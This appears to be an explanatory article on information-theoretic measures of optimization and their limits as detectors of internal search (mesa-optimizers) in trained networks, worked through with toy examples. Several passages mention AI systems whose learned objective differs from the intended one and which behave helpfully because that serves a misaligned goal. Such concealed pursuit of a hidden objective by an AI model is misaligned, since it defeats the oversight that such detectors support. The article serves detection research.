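# Using information-theoretic measures of optimization to detect optimizers inside trained AI systems

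## What counts as an optimizer inside a trained network

An optimizer is a system that steers outcomes toward a target. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees is a simple example, and a chess program is a more complex one. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, offers several ways to measure this steering, usually in bits. AI safety researchers care about these measures because a trained neural network might contain an optimizer that nobody designed, and a measurement might reveal it.

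### How training could produce one

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the network's architecture and a loss function, which measures how badly the network does at some task. A training algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then sets the weights by repeatedly shifting each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure does not determine how the trained network computes its answers. A network with a low loss might use many rules of thumb or something closer to planning.

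In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer when it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta") and the criterion its search applies the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the loss but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to yield good scores in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Its search might aim at doors or at red things, and the training scores would be the same. In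 a maze with a blue door and a red vase, an agent searching for doors would go to the door, while one searching for red things would go to the vase.

This definition concerns structure, as Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. A human designer did the searching that produced it. Their "optimizer" is therefore narrower than the everyday notion of a thing that steers outcomes. "Internal search" is a better name for what they mean, which is computation inside a network that generates options, compares them by some criterion and selects one.

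Why would training end in a search at all? One of their arguments turns on variety. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let training have P bits to spend on an environment with N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. If training spends everything on tuning fixed responses, each instance gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x fresh bits in every instance, so that each one gets

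(P − f(x))/N + x.

Adding the search gives more bits per instance than tuning alone once N exceeds f(x)/x. In a hypothetical case, P is 1,000 and a search worth 10 bits uses 200 of that. With 10 instances, tuning alone gives 100 bits per instance, and adding the search lowers this to 90. With 100 instances, tuning alone gives 10 bits per instance, and adding the search raises this to 18.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also makes an argument from compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. The paper also gives reasons why training might not produce an optimizer. A penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. Gradient descent moves in small steps and may never reach an algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. A purely tabular model, which learns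 a separate output for each input, cannot be a mesa-optimizer at all. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether a given network searches, so someone has to examine the network.

### Three claims that come apart

Someone who applies a detector to a network might want to support any of three claims: that the network's actions depend on the state of its surroundings, that its behaviour is goal-directed, or that it runs an internal search. People easily confuse these claims but should keep them separate.

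State dependence is the weakest criterion for an optimizer. A working thermostat meets it, because it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. A faulty thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the last digit of the temperature reading is even also meets it. An observer who knows the reading can perfectly predict what either device will do, but only the working one keeps the room near 20 degrees.

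These two devices differ in goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing a goal explains a system's behaviour, whatever the mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Assuming that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees predicts the working one's behaviour very well, but the faulty one's no better than chance.

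An observer can still count the faulty one as an optimizer by crediting it with the goal of heating on even digits. Hubinger and colleagues made the general point that any object, even a bottle cap, perfectly optimizes the objective of doing whatever it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. One of its examples is the difficulty of distinguishing the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. This is a good objection to a score on its own. It has less force if the analyst lists the admissible goals beforehand, because whether one of those goals predicts the behaviour then has a definite answer, although that answer depends on the list.

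A memorised table of good chess moves pairs each position with a move. Its moves depend on the board, and the goal of winning predicts them, but using the table involves only lookup. Whoever compiled it did the searching beforehand, as the designer did for the bottle cap. A chess engine instead searches during play, generating continuations, evaluating the positions they lead to and picking a move. If the table and the engine give the same move in every position, any quantity computed from boards and moves alone is equal for both. Internal search also doesn't guarantee the other two properties, that the moves depend on the board and that the goal predicts them. If the engine's output is disconnected and a random generator chooses the moves, the engine still searches, but its search has no effect on the moves played.

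No complete table exists for chess, but a trained network can play it well without a search program attached. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 270-million-parameter network trained to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Without a search program, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs it rated 2299, against 2470 for a version of AlphaZero that used tree search. Nearly every new game reaches positions absent from the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the result. Strong play is evidently a poor sign of search, but the lack of an attached search program does not rule out search within the weights.

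Researchers have found partial cases inside such networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that chooses moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero and found that it represents moves it would make later in the best line of play. Looking ahead along one line does not amount to comparing several, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of alternative lines in the same network. Interfering with the squares that matter to one sequence of moves often led the network to choose the other. The clearest example so far is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how it extends candidate paths, prunes bad ones and lets the strongest suppress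 the others. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, but regard it as unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

Hubinger argues in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the mechanism behind a model's behaviour matters, because a model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics can look identical in training and then generalise very differently. This worry grows as models become more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a misaligned objective may behave helpfully because doing so serves that objective.

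There is also a proof that networks with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that for every recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its earlier state back into itself, and any chosen time horizon, there is a network without feedback that has the same input-output behaviour. They also trained 30 recurrent networks on a single task. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the relevant variable had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Neither result is about search specifically, but they mean that a claim about internal search needs either evidence from inside the network or an argument that rules out the behaviourally equivalent alternatives.

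### Entropy and its relatives

The measures of optimization are built mostly from five formulas. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain the basic ones using coins, which work well as examples here too.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable X, where p(x) is the probability of each value x:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81, and a two-headed coin has 0. Entropy is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural instead of base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

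Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once Y is known. Mutual information is the amount that knowing Y removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If two coins are each fair but land the same way 80% of the time, seeing one reduces the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so their mutual information is 0.28 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. A network's action therefore depends on its state if the mutual information between them exceeds zero. This mutual information is 1 bit for the working thermostat if the heater is on half the time, and also 1 bit for the faulty one if even and odd digits are equally common.

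Conditional mutual information measures what X and Y share once a third variable Z is known. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* gives it in a form equivalent to

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Two independent fair coins have no mutual information, but an observer who knows whether they match can work out either coin from the other, so their mutual information conditional on that fact is 1 bit. Conditioning can also remove a dependence. An agent's action and what happens next may be correlated only because both depend on the present situation, and holding that situation fixed shows how the action itself is related to the result.

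The last quantity compares two probability distributions for the same variable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. It depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, a coin that lands heads three times in four diverges from a fair coin by 0.19 bits, but the divergence in the other direction is 0.21 bits. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent.

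### What a detector needs

To detect optimizers, a measure of optimization needs a baseline and a threshold with known error rates. The baseline is a distribution or policy that stands for no optimization. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, subtract the score of a uniformly random guess, so that zero means "no better than chance". The analyst declares an optimizer present when the measure exceeds the threshold. The error rates are how often this gives a false alarm and how often it misses a real optimizer.

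Error rates deserve more attention than they usually get, because when optimizers are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks run an internal search, and a detector misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will raise 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. Many evaluations report AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. This measure is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it doesn't give the false positive rate at the threshold a detector would use. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which covers lie detection in language models, uses AUROC as its main metric and acknowledges that a detector in real use would need strict limits on false positives.

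Estimating error rates also requires examples whose true status is known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception. Known examples are somewhat easier to find for optimizers, at least among small systems, because we know that a lookup table does not search and that a programmed engine does, but nobody knows the true status of a large language model.

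Confirming a claim about a network's mechanism also takes a minimum number of trials on average. He and colleagues define an information distance D*, which is roughly the KL divergence per trial, under the best available experiment, between the network's actual mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. A test that limits false alarms to a rate α and is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. For a 5% rate and a distance of 0.01 nats, the minimum is about 300 trials. If the distance is zero, as it is between behavioural twins when the experimenter sees only behaviour, no number of trials is enough.

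The main reason to start from information theory is that entropy and mutual information require no prior list of goals. The method of MacDermott and colleagues needs a utility function, or at least a class of them, and an analyst might leave out an objective that arose by accident in training. Information measures also pick up nonlinear relationships that an ordinary correlation misses, and they use the same unit for thermostats, chess players and language models. The common unit makes it easy to compare systems carelessly, though. A choice between two settings can carry at most 1 bit, while a choice among 30 legal chess moves can carry nearly 5, so a higher reading may only reflect a larger number of options.

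This generality limits what the measure can show. Timme and Lapish give the example of two neurons that share 0.05 bits of information. We can conclude from this figure that their activity is related, but not even whether one excites or inhibits the other. Similarly, positive mutual information between a network's state and its actions is evidence only that the actions depend on the state, so the working thermostat and the faulty one would both pass.

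## Choosing the quantity to measure

Researchers have proposed several quantities for measuring optimization or something close to it, including the mutual information between state and action. These quantities can give completely different results for the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues show this with an example small enough to work out by hand.

A mouse starts at the centre of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal chance, and the mouse can tell which. It moves left or right, and so gets the cheese or misses it. Let S be the side the cheese is on, D the mouse's move and T the result (cheese or no cheese). Now consider five mice:

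- The random mouse tosses a fair coin.
- The 80% mouse goes towards the cheese four times in five, whichever side it is on.
- The seeker always goes towards the cheese.
- The avoider always goes the other way.
- The left-turner always goes left, and lives in a cage where the cheese is always on the left.

MacDermott and colleagues compare the 80% mouse with the seeker. The other three are here to cause trouble.

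### Six measures

The 80% mouse's move matches the side of the cheese as often as the two linked coins matched each other, so the mutual information I(S;D) is again 0.28 bits. It is 1 bit for both the seeker and the avoider, because the side of the cheese completely determines their moves.

Entropy reduction is the entropy of the initial state minus the entropy of the final state, here H(S) − H(T). Before the seeker moves, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side (1 bit). Afterwards the seeker certainly has it (0 bits), so the reduction is 1 bit. Unlike the other five measures, this one can be negative. If a mouse in the left-turner's cage chooses its turn by tossing a coin, the initial state is known but the final state is uncertain, so the reduction is −1 bit. The result also depends on how the final state is defined. If T included where the mouse ended up as well as whether it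 had the cheese, the seeker's entropy reduction would be 0.

Other quantities measure how actions affect the world. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "effective empowerment" for the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states, given the current state, under the agent's actual policy. For the mouse, this is I(D;T|S). For longer tasks, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) picks the later state a random number of steps ahead and averages over the states the agent encounters.

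Plain empowerment ignores the actual policy and takes the largest value that any policy could reach:

max over p(d|s) of I(D;T|S).

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, borrowing the idea of channel capacity from communication theory. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe the agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later sensor readings as the output. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information the agent could send through it by its choice of actions. A mouse that can choose between cheese and no cheese has an empowerment of 1 bit.

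That figure assumes the calculation accounts for which side the cheese is on. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes this context-dependent empowerment from a context-free version, which averages over the states of the world before computing the capacity. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse gets it half the time whichever way it goes, so the context-free empowerment is 0 even though the mouse has complete control over whether it eats.

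Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose. It needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, here +1 for cheese and −1 for none. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. The result is a family of imaginary mice that differ in how well they pursue the cheese and have no other regularities. In this task they all have the form

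m(d|s) ∝ exp(β U(d,s)),

where U(d,s) is the utility of move d when the cheese is on side s. The number β sets the competence: at zero the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. MEG is the margin by which the best-fitting member of the family beats a uniform guess at predicting the real mouse:

MEG = max over m of E[log₂ m(D|S) − log₂(1/n)],

where n is the number of possible moves. The best fit to the 80% mouse has β = ln 2. Its predictions have an average log-probability of −0.72 bits, against −1 for a uniform guess, so the MEG is 0.28 bits (0.19 nats, in the units of the original).

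The last measure uses only results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes therefore counts as 2 bits, because 2/8 is one in four. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the fraction with a probability under a default distribution P₀, which describes what would happen without the action, and then takes an average:

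E[−log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as T)].

If the default is a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin, getting the cheese counts as 1 bit and missing it as 0, so a mouse's expected score equals its success rate.

### The scores

All scores are in bits.

| Mouse | Mutual information I(S;D) | Entropy reduction H(S)−H(T) | Effective empowerment | Empowerment | MEG for the cheese | Expected outcome-ranking bits |
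|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Seeker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoider | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left-turner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual information and entropy reduction agree for all five mice, but only because the example is symmetrical. For a mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left and guesses when it is on the right, mutual information is 0.31 bits but entropy reduction is 0.19 bits.

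### A goal in an unchanging world

The left-turner gets the cheese every time, but its mutual information is 0. Mutual information measures how the move varies with the state, and the state never varies in this cage. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar general result. The paper defines an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions, and shows that it is zero in every deterministic environment, however adaptable the agent is. The agent has nothing to react to because such an environment could not have unfolded differently.

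MEG gives the left-turner the maximum score of 1 bit, but this doesn't show that MEG is the better detector, because a clockwork toy that can only turn left would get the same score in this cage. Either would also score 1 bit if the analyst replaced the goal of getting the cheese with the goal of being on the left. Yudkowsky points out that we don't need to say a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts the same thing more simply.

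The two measures disagree about the left-turner because they use different baselines. Mutual information compares a prediction made from the state with one made from the mouse's overall habits, whereas MEG compares a prediction made from the goal with a uniform guess. For a single decision based on S, it follows from the definitions that

MEG ≤ I(S;D) + D(p(D)‖uniform).

The two sides are equal when some member of the cheese-pursuing family matches the mouse exactly. The last term is the KL divergence of the mouse's overall distribution of moves from a uniform distribution, so it measures how uneven those moves are. It is 0 for the first four mice and 1 bit for the left-turner. The left-turner's whole MEG score therefore comes from always making the same move.

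The same inequality allows the opposite case, such as the faulty thermostat, which has 1 bit of mutual information but no MEG for the goal of 20 degrees.

Moving the cheese to the right would show whether the left-turner is seeking cheese or just turning left. Abel and colleagues build this kind of variation into their definition by taking the largest information flow over a set of environments. MEG as defined uses only the environment the analyst supplies. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it may indicate a goal that fits the system's behaviour only in that environment, and they suggest looking at how the behaviour changes under interventions.

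### Why a perfect agent has no effective empowerment

Effective empowerment ranks the first three mice backwards. The random mouse has the most and the seeker has none. The reason is in the formula:

I(D;T|S) = H(D|S) − H(D|S,T).

The first term on the right is the randomness left in the move once the state is known. A deterministic policy has none, because the state fixes the action. The second term cannot be negative, so the difference has to be 0. This argument doesn't depend on the cheese or on how much the action matters, so even an agent with very large effects on the world would score 0 if each state allowed it only one action.

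For the mouse, effective empowerment equals the randomness H(D|S). An observer who knows where the cheese was and whether the mouse got it can work out which way the mouse went, so the second term is zero. In a richer environment, some of the randomness might not affect later states, and effective empowerment would then be lower than H(D|S).

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for sequences of actions. It shows that, once the goal is given, deterministic pursuit of it generates no information from actions to outcomes. It calls maximising this information and pursuing a goal opposite activities, because maximising the information requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

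Effective empowerment is nonetheless connected with success in some settings. Myers and colleagues prove that, over long horizons, it gives a lower bound on the square of an agent's average reward, and Song and colleagues report that it rises with task performance in most of their tests on language model agents. The theorem averages over many possible rewards, spread evenly over the states of the environment, and assumes that the agent pursues its reward with some fixed degree of competence. It therefore doesn't cover the random mouse, which pursues nothing. It is also consistent with the seeker's score, since a lower bound of zero allows any amount of success.

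What matters is whether the goal changes. Imagine a moody mouse that craves cheese on half of all days, detests it on the other half, and acts on its mood without error. To an observer who cannot see the mood, its move looks like a coin toss even when the side of the cheese is known, so its effective empowerment is 1 bit. To an observer who can see the mood, the move is fully determined and the effective empowerment is 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the general rule. For a given starting state,

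information from actions to outcomes = information about the goal in the outcomes + information from actions to outcomes once the goal is known.

The moody mouse's bit is entirely information about the goal, while the random mouse's bit is entirely noise. Effective empowerment alone doesn't distinguish the two, and noise can come from incompetence. Song and colleagues found that small models could raise their scores by making a variety of invalid tool calls.

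The moody mouse matches the random mouse on all six measures. Every entry in the table depends only on the joint distribution of S, D and T, which is the same for both mice, and on the analyst's choices of utility and default. A perfectly goal-directed system can therefore look random if its goal varies and the analyst has not recorded the goal. Recording the mood would reveal the difference, because the mutual information between S and D given the mood is 1 bit for the moody mouse and 0 for the random one.

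### Empowerment without a policy

Plain empowerment is 1 bit for every mouse because the formula replaces the mouse's policy with the best possible one. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states that the definition concerns potential actions, whatever the agent actually does. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, regardless of what the driver intends.

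Empowerment might still help estimate how much an optimizer could do in that position, but even then it can mislead, because it counts all influence equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that chooses between two control arrangements for a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. In one arrangement, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but none of the switches affects the goals. With eight options per step, empowerment is 3 bits per step, or 9 bits in total. In the other arrangement, the person can reach whichever of the four goals they have, but empowerment is only 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches.

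They built that case to make the measures diverge, so they also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal and there were no irrelevant switches to influence. In 58% of the environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the one whose outcomes gave the most information about the agent's goal. The two quantities are clearly related, but one is a poor substitute for the other even under these favourable conditions.

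### Seeking and avoiding

The seeker and the avoider behave in opposite ways, but only the outcome-ranking measure distinguishes them. Both score the full 1 bit on mutual information, entropy reduction and MEG. The two kinds of empowerment don't distinguish them either, and would be poor detectors of both for the reasons already given.

Mutual information is the same for the cheese-seeker and the cheese-avoider because it doesn't depend on how the moves are labeled. Swapping "left" and "right" in the avoider's moves turns it into the seeker but only reorders the probabilities in the formula. Entropy reduction has a similar limitation, because entropy is zero whether the agent is certain to have the cheese or certain not to have it.

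Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person has one of two equally likely goals and a device that delivers the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If someone crosses the wires so that each goal produces the other's result, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 90% to zero. They prove that no statistic that stays the same under such relabelling can guarantee any level of success.

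MEG deliberately does not distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it. Its family of imaginary mice includes mice with negative values of β, which avoid the cheese with varying competence. MacDermott and colleagues argue that the measure should reflect how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and that never getting the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. They also offer a signed version, which multiplies the score by −1 if the policy earns less utility than a random one, so the mouse that never gets the cheese would score −1.

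An analyst needs the sign to tell whether a system serves its user, but may be better off without it when looking for unknown optimizers. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese is steering just as much as one that reliably finds it, and without the sign, an analyst who guessed the goal backwards would still get a high reading. The avoider's expected outcome-ranking score is 0, below the random mouse's 0.5, so a search for high scores would miss it.

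Another problem is that the random mouse scores 0.5 bits, so zero doesn't mean "no optimization" on this scale. The offset grows with the number of outcomes. For a continuum of outcomes, behaviour that exactly follows the default distribution scores 1.44 bits on average, and an analyst has to subtract this before interpreting the result.

Even a score well above the default may be evidence against an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none is present, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. So the score shouldn't be treated as the strength of the evidence. The analyst needs to compare the probability of the outcome with an optimizer to its probability without one, and the ranking provides only something close to the second.

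### Matching measures to claims

Mutual information is the natural choice for showing that a network's actions depend on the state of its surroundings, provided that the state varies enough for a dependence to show. Entropy reduction can support this claim less directly, because some of the reduction may come from a blind policy, whose actions are independent of the state. A bound that Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* shows that only the reduction beyond what the best blind policy achieves requires information about the state.

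MEG measures goal-directedness towards whatever goals the analyst considers. If the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over all utility functions of a chosen variable. For T this is easy, because only three cases matter: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. But if the class of utility functions over a system's own actions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

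A high outcome-ranking score is weaker evidence of a goal, because the score doesn't depend on how the outcome came about. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher, even though most of the credit for that score should go to whoever built the button.

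Neither kind of empowerment can establish state dependence or goal-directedness by itself. High effective empowerment shows that the agent's actions vary and that this variation affects what happens next, which is also true of the random mouse. Plain empowerment measures only the opportunities available to the agent.

None of the six measures can show that a system searches internally if the analyst computes them only from S, D and T. As with the chess table and the chess engine, a seeker that follows two stored rules and one that compares both moves would get identical scores, so telling them apart would require variables from inside the mouse. As a step in this direction for neural networks, MacDermott and colleagues propose computing MEG with utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input.

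## What a large entropy reduction proves

When an agent acts on a system many times and the final states are far more predictable than the initial ones, the agent may have responded to each initial state, or it may have done the same thing every time. The Touchette-Lloyd bound helps to distinguish these explanations because it relates the entropy reduction to the most that a policy blind to the initial state could achieve.

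### The bound and its proof

As with the mice, let S be the initial state, D the action and T the final state. The environment's dynamics, p(t|s,d), give the probability of each final state for every combination of initial state and action. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove that

H(S) − H(T) ≤ B + I(S;D),

where B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution of states. The bound needs this term because in some environments entropy falls with no controller at all. To find B, it is enough to consider policies that always take the same action. A blind policy that chooses at random adds its own randomness to the result, so it never beats the best single action in its mixture.

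The proof treats a policy that sees the state as a collection of blind ones.

1. Pick an action d and keep only the occasions on which the agent took it. The initial states on those occasions have the distribution p(s|d), and the final states are distributed just as they would be if a policy of always taking d had started from p(s|d). That policy is blind, so H(S|D=d) − H(T|D=d) ≤ B.
2. This holds for every action, so it holds on average: H(S|D) − H(T|D) ≤ B.
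3. Knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(T) ≥ H(T|D), and therefore H(S|D) − H(T) ≤ B.
4. Adding I(S;D) = H(S) − H(S|D) to both sides gives the bound.

B has to cover every initial distribution because of step 1. The states in which an agent chooses d may be distributed very differently from states in general, so B must be large enough for any p(s|d). *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* already contained the main result, that each bit of information buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction, but did not state this condition explicitly.

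When the dynamics are deterministic, B is easy to find. An action that sends k states to the same final state can remove at most log₂ k bits, so B is log₂ of the largest number of states that any one action merges. In the mouse's cage, a given move leads to cheese if the cheese is on one side and to no cheese if it is on the other. No move merges these two states, so B is 0 and the mouse can't remove more entropy than the mutual information between its move and the side the cheese is on.

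Rearranging the bound turns it into a test:

I(S;D) ≥ H(S) − H(T) − B.

If the right-hand side is positive, the agent's actions must share at least that many bits of information with the state. An analyst who knows the dynamics can calculate this lower bound without observing the actions.

### A guessing game

A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

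Any fixed entry merges at most two strings, the entry itself and 00000, so B is 1 bit. Now let the player see the first k bits of the computer's string, copy them and fill the remaining places with ones. With k below five, this player matches 2ᵏ of the 32 strings. Those all become 00000, as does 00000 itself, so 2ᵏ + 1 strings end in the same place and the entropy falls by

((2ᵏ + 1)/32) log₂(2ᵏ + 1).

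A player who sees all five bits always matches the computer's string and removes all five bits of entropy. The number of bits a player sees is also the true mutual information between that string and the player's entry.

| Bits seen | Entropy reduction | Mutual information certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

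The test does not detect a player who sees three of the five bits, and for a player who sees four, it certifies little more than a quarter of the true amount. Changing the initial distribution can help. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits is always right and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, which certifies 3 bits.

Recording the actions also helps, because the analyst can then stop at step 2 of the proof and use H(T|D) in place of H(T). In the original game, after the four-bit player enters a string, the output is either 00000 or the entry with its last digit changed to 0. These two outputs are equally likely, and they differ unless the entry is 00001, so H(T|D) is 15/16 of a bit and the test certifies 3.06 bits. But an analyst who has recorded both the states and the actions could estimate the mutual information directly and would hardly need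 a lower bound.

A low reading is no evidence that an agent is blind. A player who sees the whole string and enters it with every digit flipped has 5 bits of mutual information but never matches, so the entropy doesn't fall. An agent that is trying to reach its goal can also waste information. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that takes a noisy measurement of a system's position and tries to bring the system to zero. If the position's variance is three times the noise's, the measurement carries 1 bit of information about the position. A controller that moves the system back by the full measured amount removes only 0.79 bits of entropy, because it acts on the noise as well as the signal. One that moves it back by three quarters of that amount removes the whole bit. The test therefore responds to information that the agent uses well.

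### Why the baseline covers every starting point

The inequality is false if an agent is compared with the best blind policy facing the same initial distribution, though that comparison may seem fairer. Suppose a wrong guess in the game now produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1. A player who sees the string always matches it and removes 4 bits of entropy, using 4 bits of information. The best a blind player can do is enter a string that the computer never picks. The output is then equally likely to be any of 31 strings, so its entropy is 4.95 bits, 0.95 more than at the start. The sighted player therefore removes 4.95 bits more than the blind player, so the inequality would require at least 4.95 bits of mutual information, when the true figure is 4.

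With the correct baseline, the test certifies exactly 4 bits, which is the right answer. B is 0 in this version of the game. A blind player who starts from a known string can enter that string every time, which keeps the entropy at zero, and no initial distribution lets a blind player do better.

The difference is much larger when the channel requires a password. Suppose a channel delivers a million-bit message if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise delivers only zeros. A sender who has to guess the password at random can get about a billionth of a bit through on average, while a sender who sees it can get a million bits through. Observing 50 bits therefore allows about a million more bits of optimization, contrary to the natural conjecture that each observed bit allows at most one more.

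This doesn't contradict the Touchette-Lloyd bound, because the million bits measure how much the output can reveal about the message the sender chose, a quantity related to empowerment. The bound concerns making the output more predictable, but a sender who makes full use of the channel sends many different messages, which makes the output less predictable.

The bound does apply if the lock protects an eraser. Suppose a record contains a random 50-bit password and a million other random bits. Entering the right password resets the whole record, including the password, to zero, while a wrong one changes nothing. An agent that reads the password removes 1,000,050 bits of entropy, and a blind agent facing the same records removes practically none. B is still a million bits, because the maximum includes initial distributions in which the password is always the same, and a blind agent could erase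 those records by entering that password every time. Subtracting B leaves 50 bits, exactly the amount that the agent read. Subtracting a baseline restricted to the actual distribution would leave about a million.

### When the entropy stays the same

The entropy reduction is zero for a thermostat that has been running for hours, because the room is near 20 degrees both before and after each adjustment. The test can still certify something if B is negative, meaning that entropy rises under every blind policy.

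Chaotic systems are the standard example, because they push nearby states apart. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* considers a controller for which every available action increases entropy by at least λ bits per step. B is then −λ, so even holding the entropy constant takes λ bits of information per step.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a continuous-time result for systems that a controller keeps in a steady state. They show that information must flow from the system to the control actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. One of their examples is a single bit that flips at random at a rate γ. To keep it at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time, a controller needs at least

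(2ρ − 1) γ ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)]

nats per unit of time. With one flip per second on average, this is about 0.5 bits per second for ρ = 0.7 and 2.5 for ρ = 0.9.

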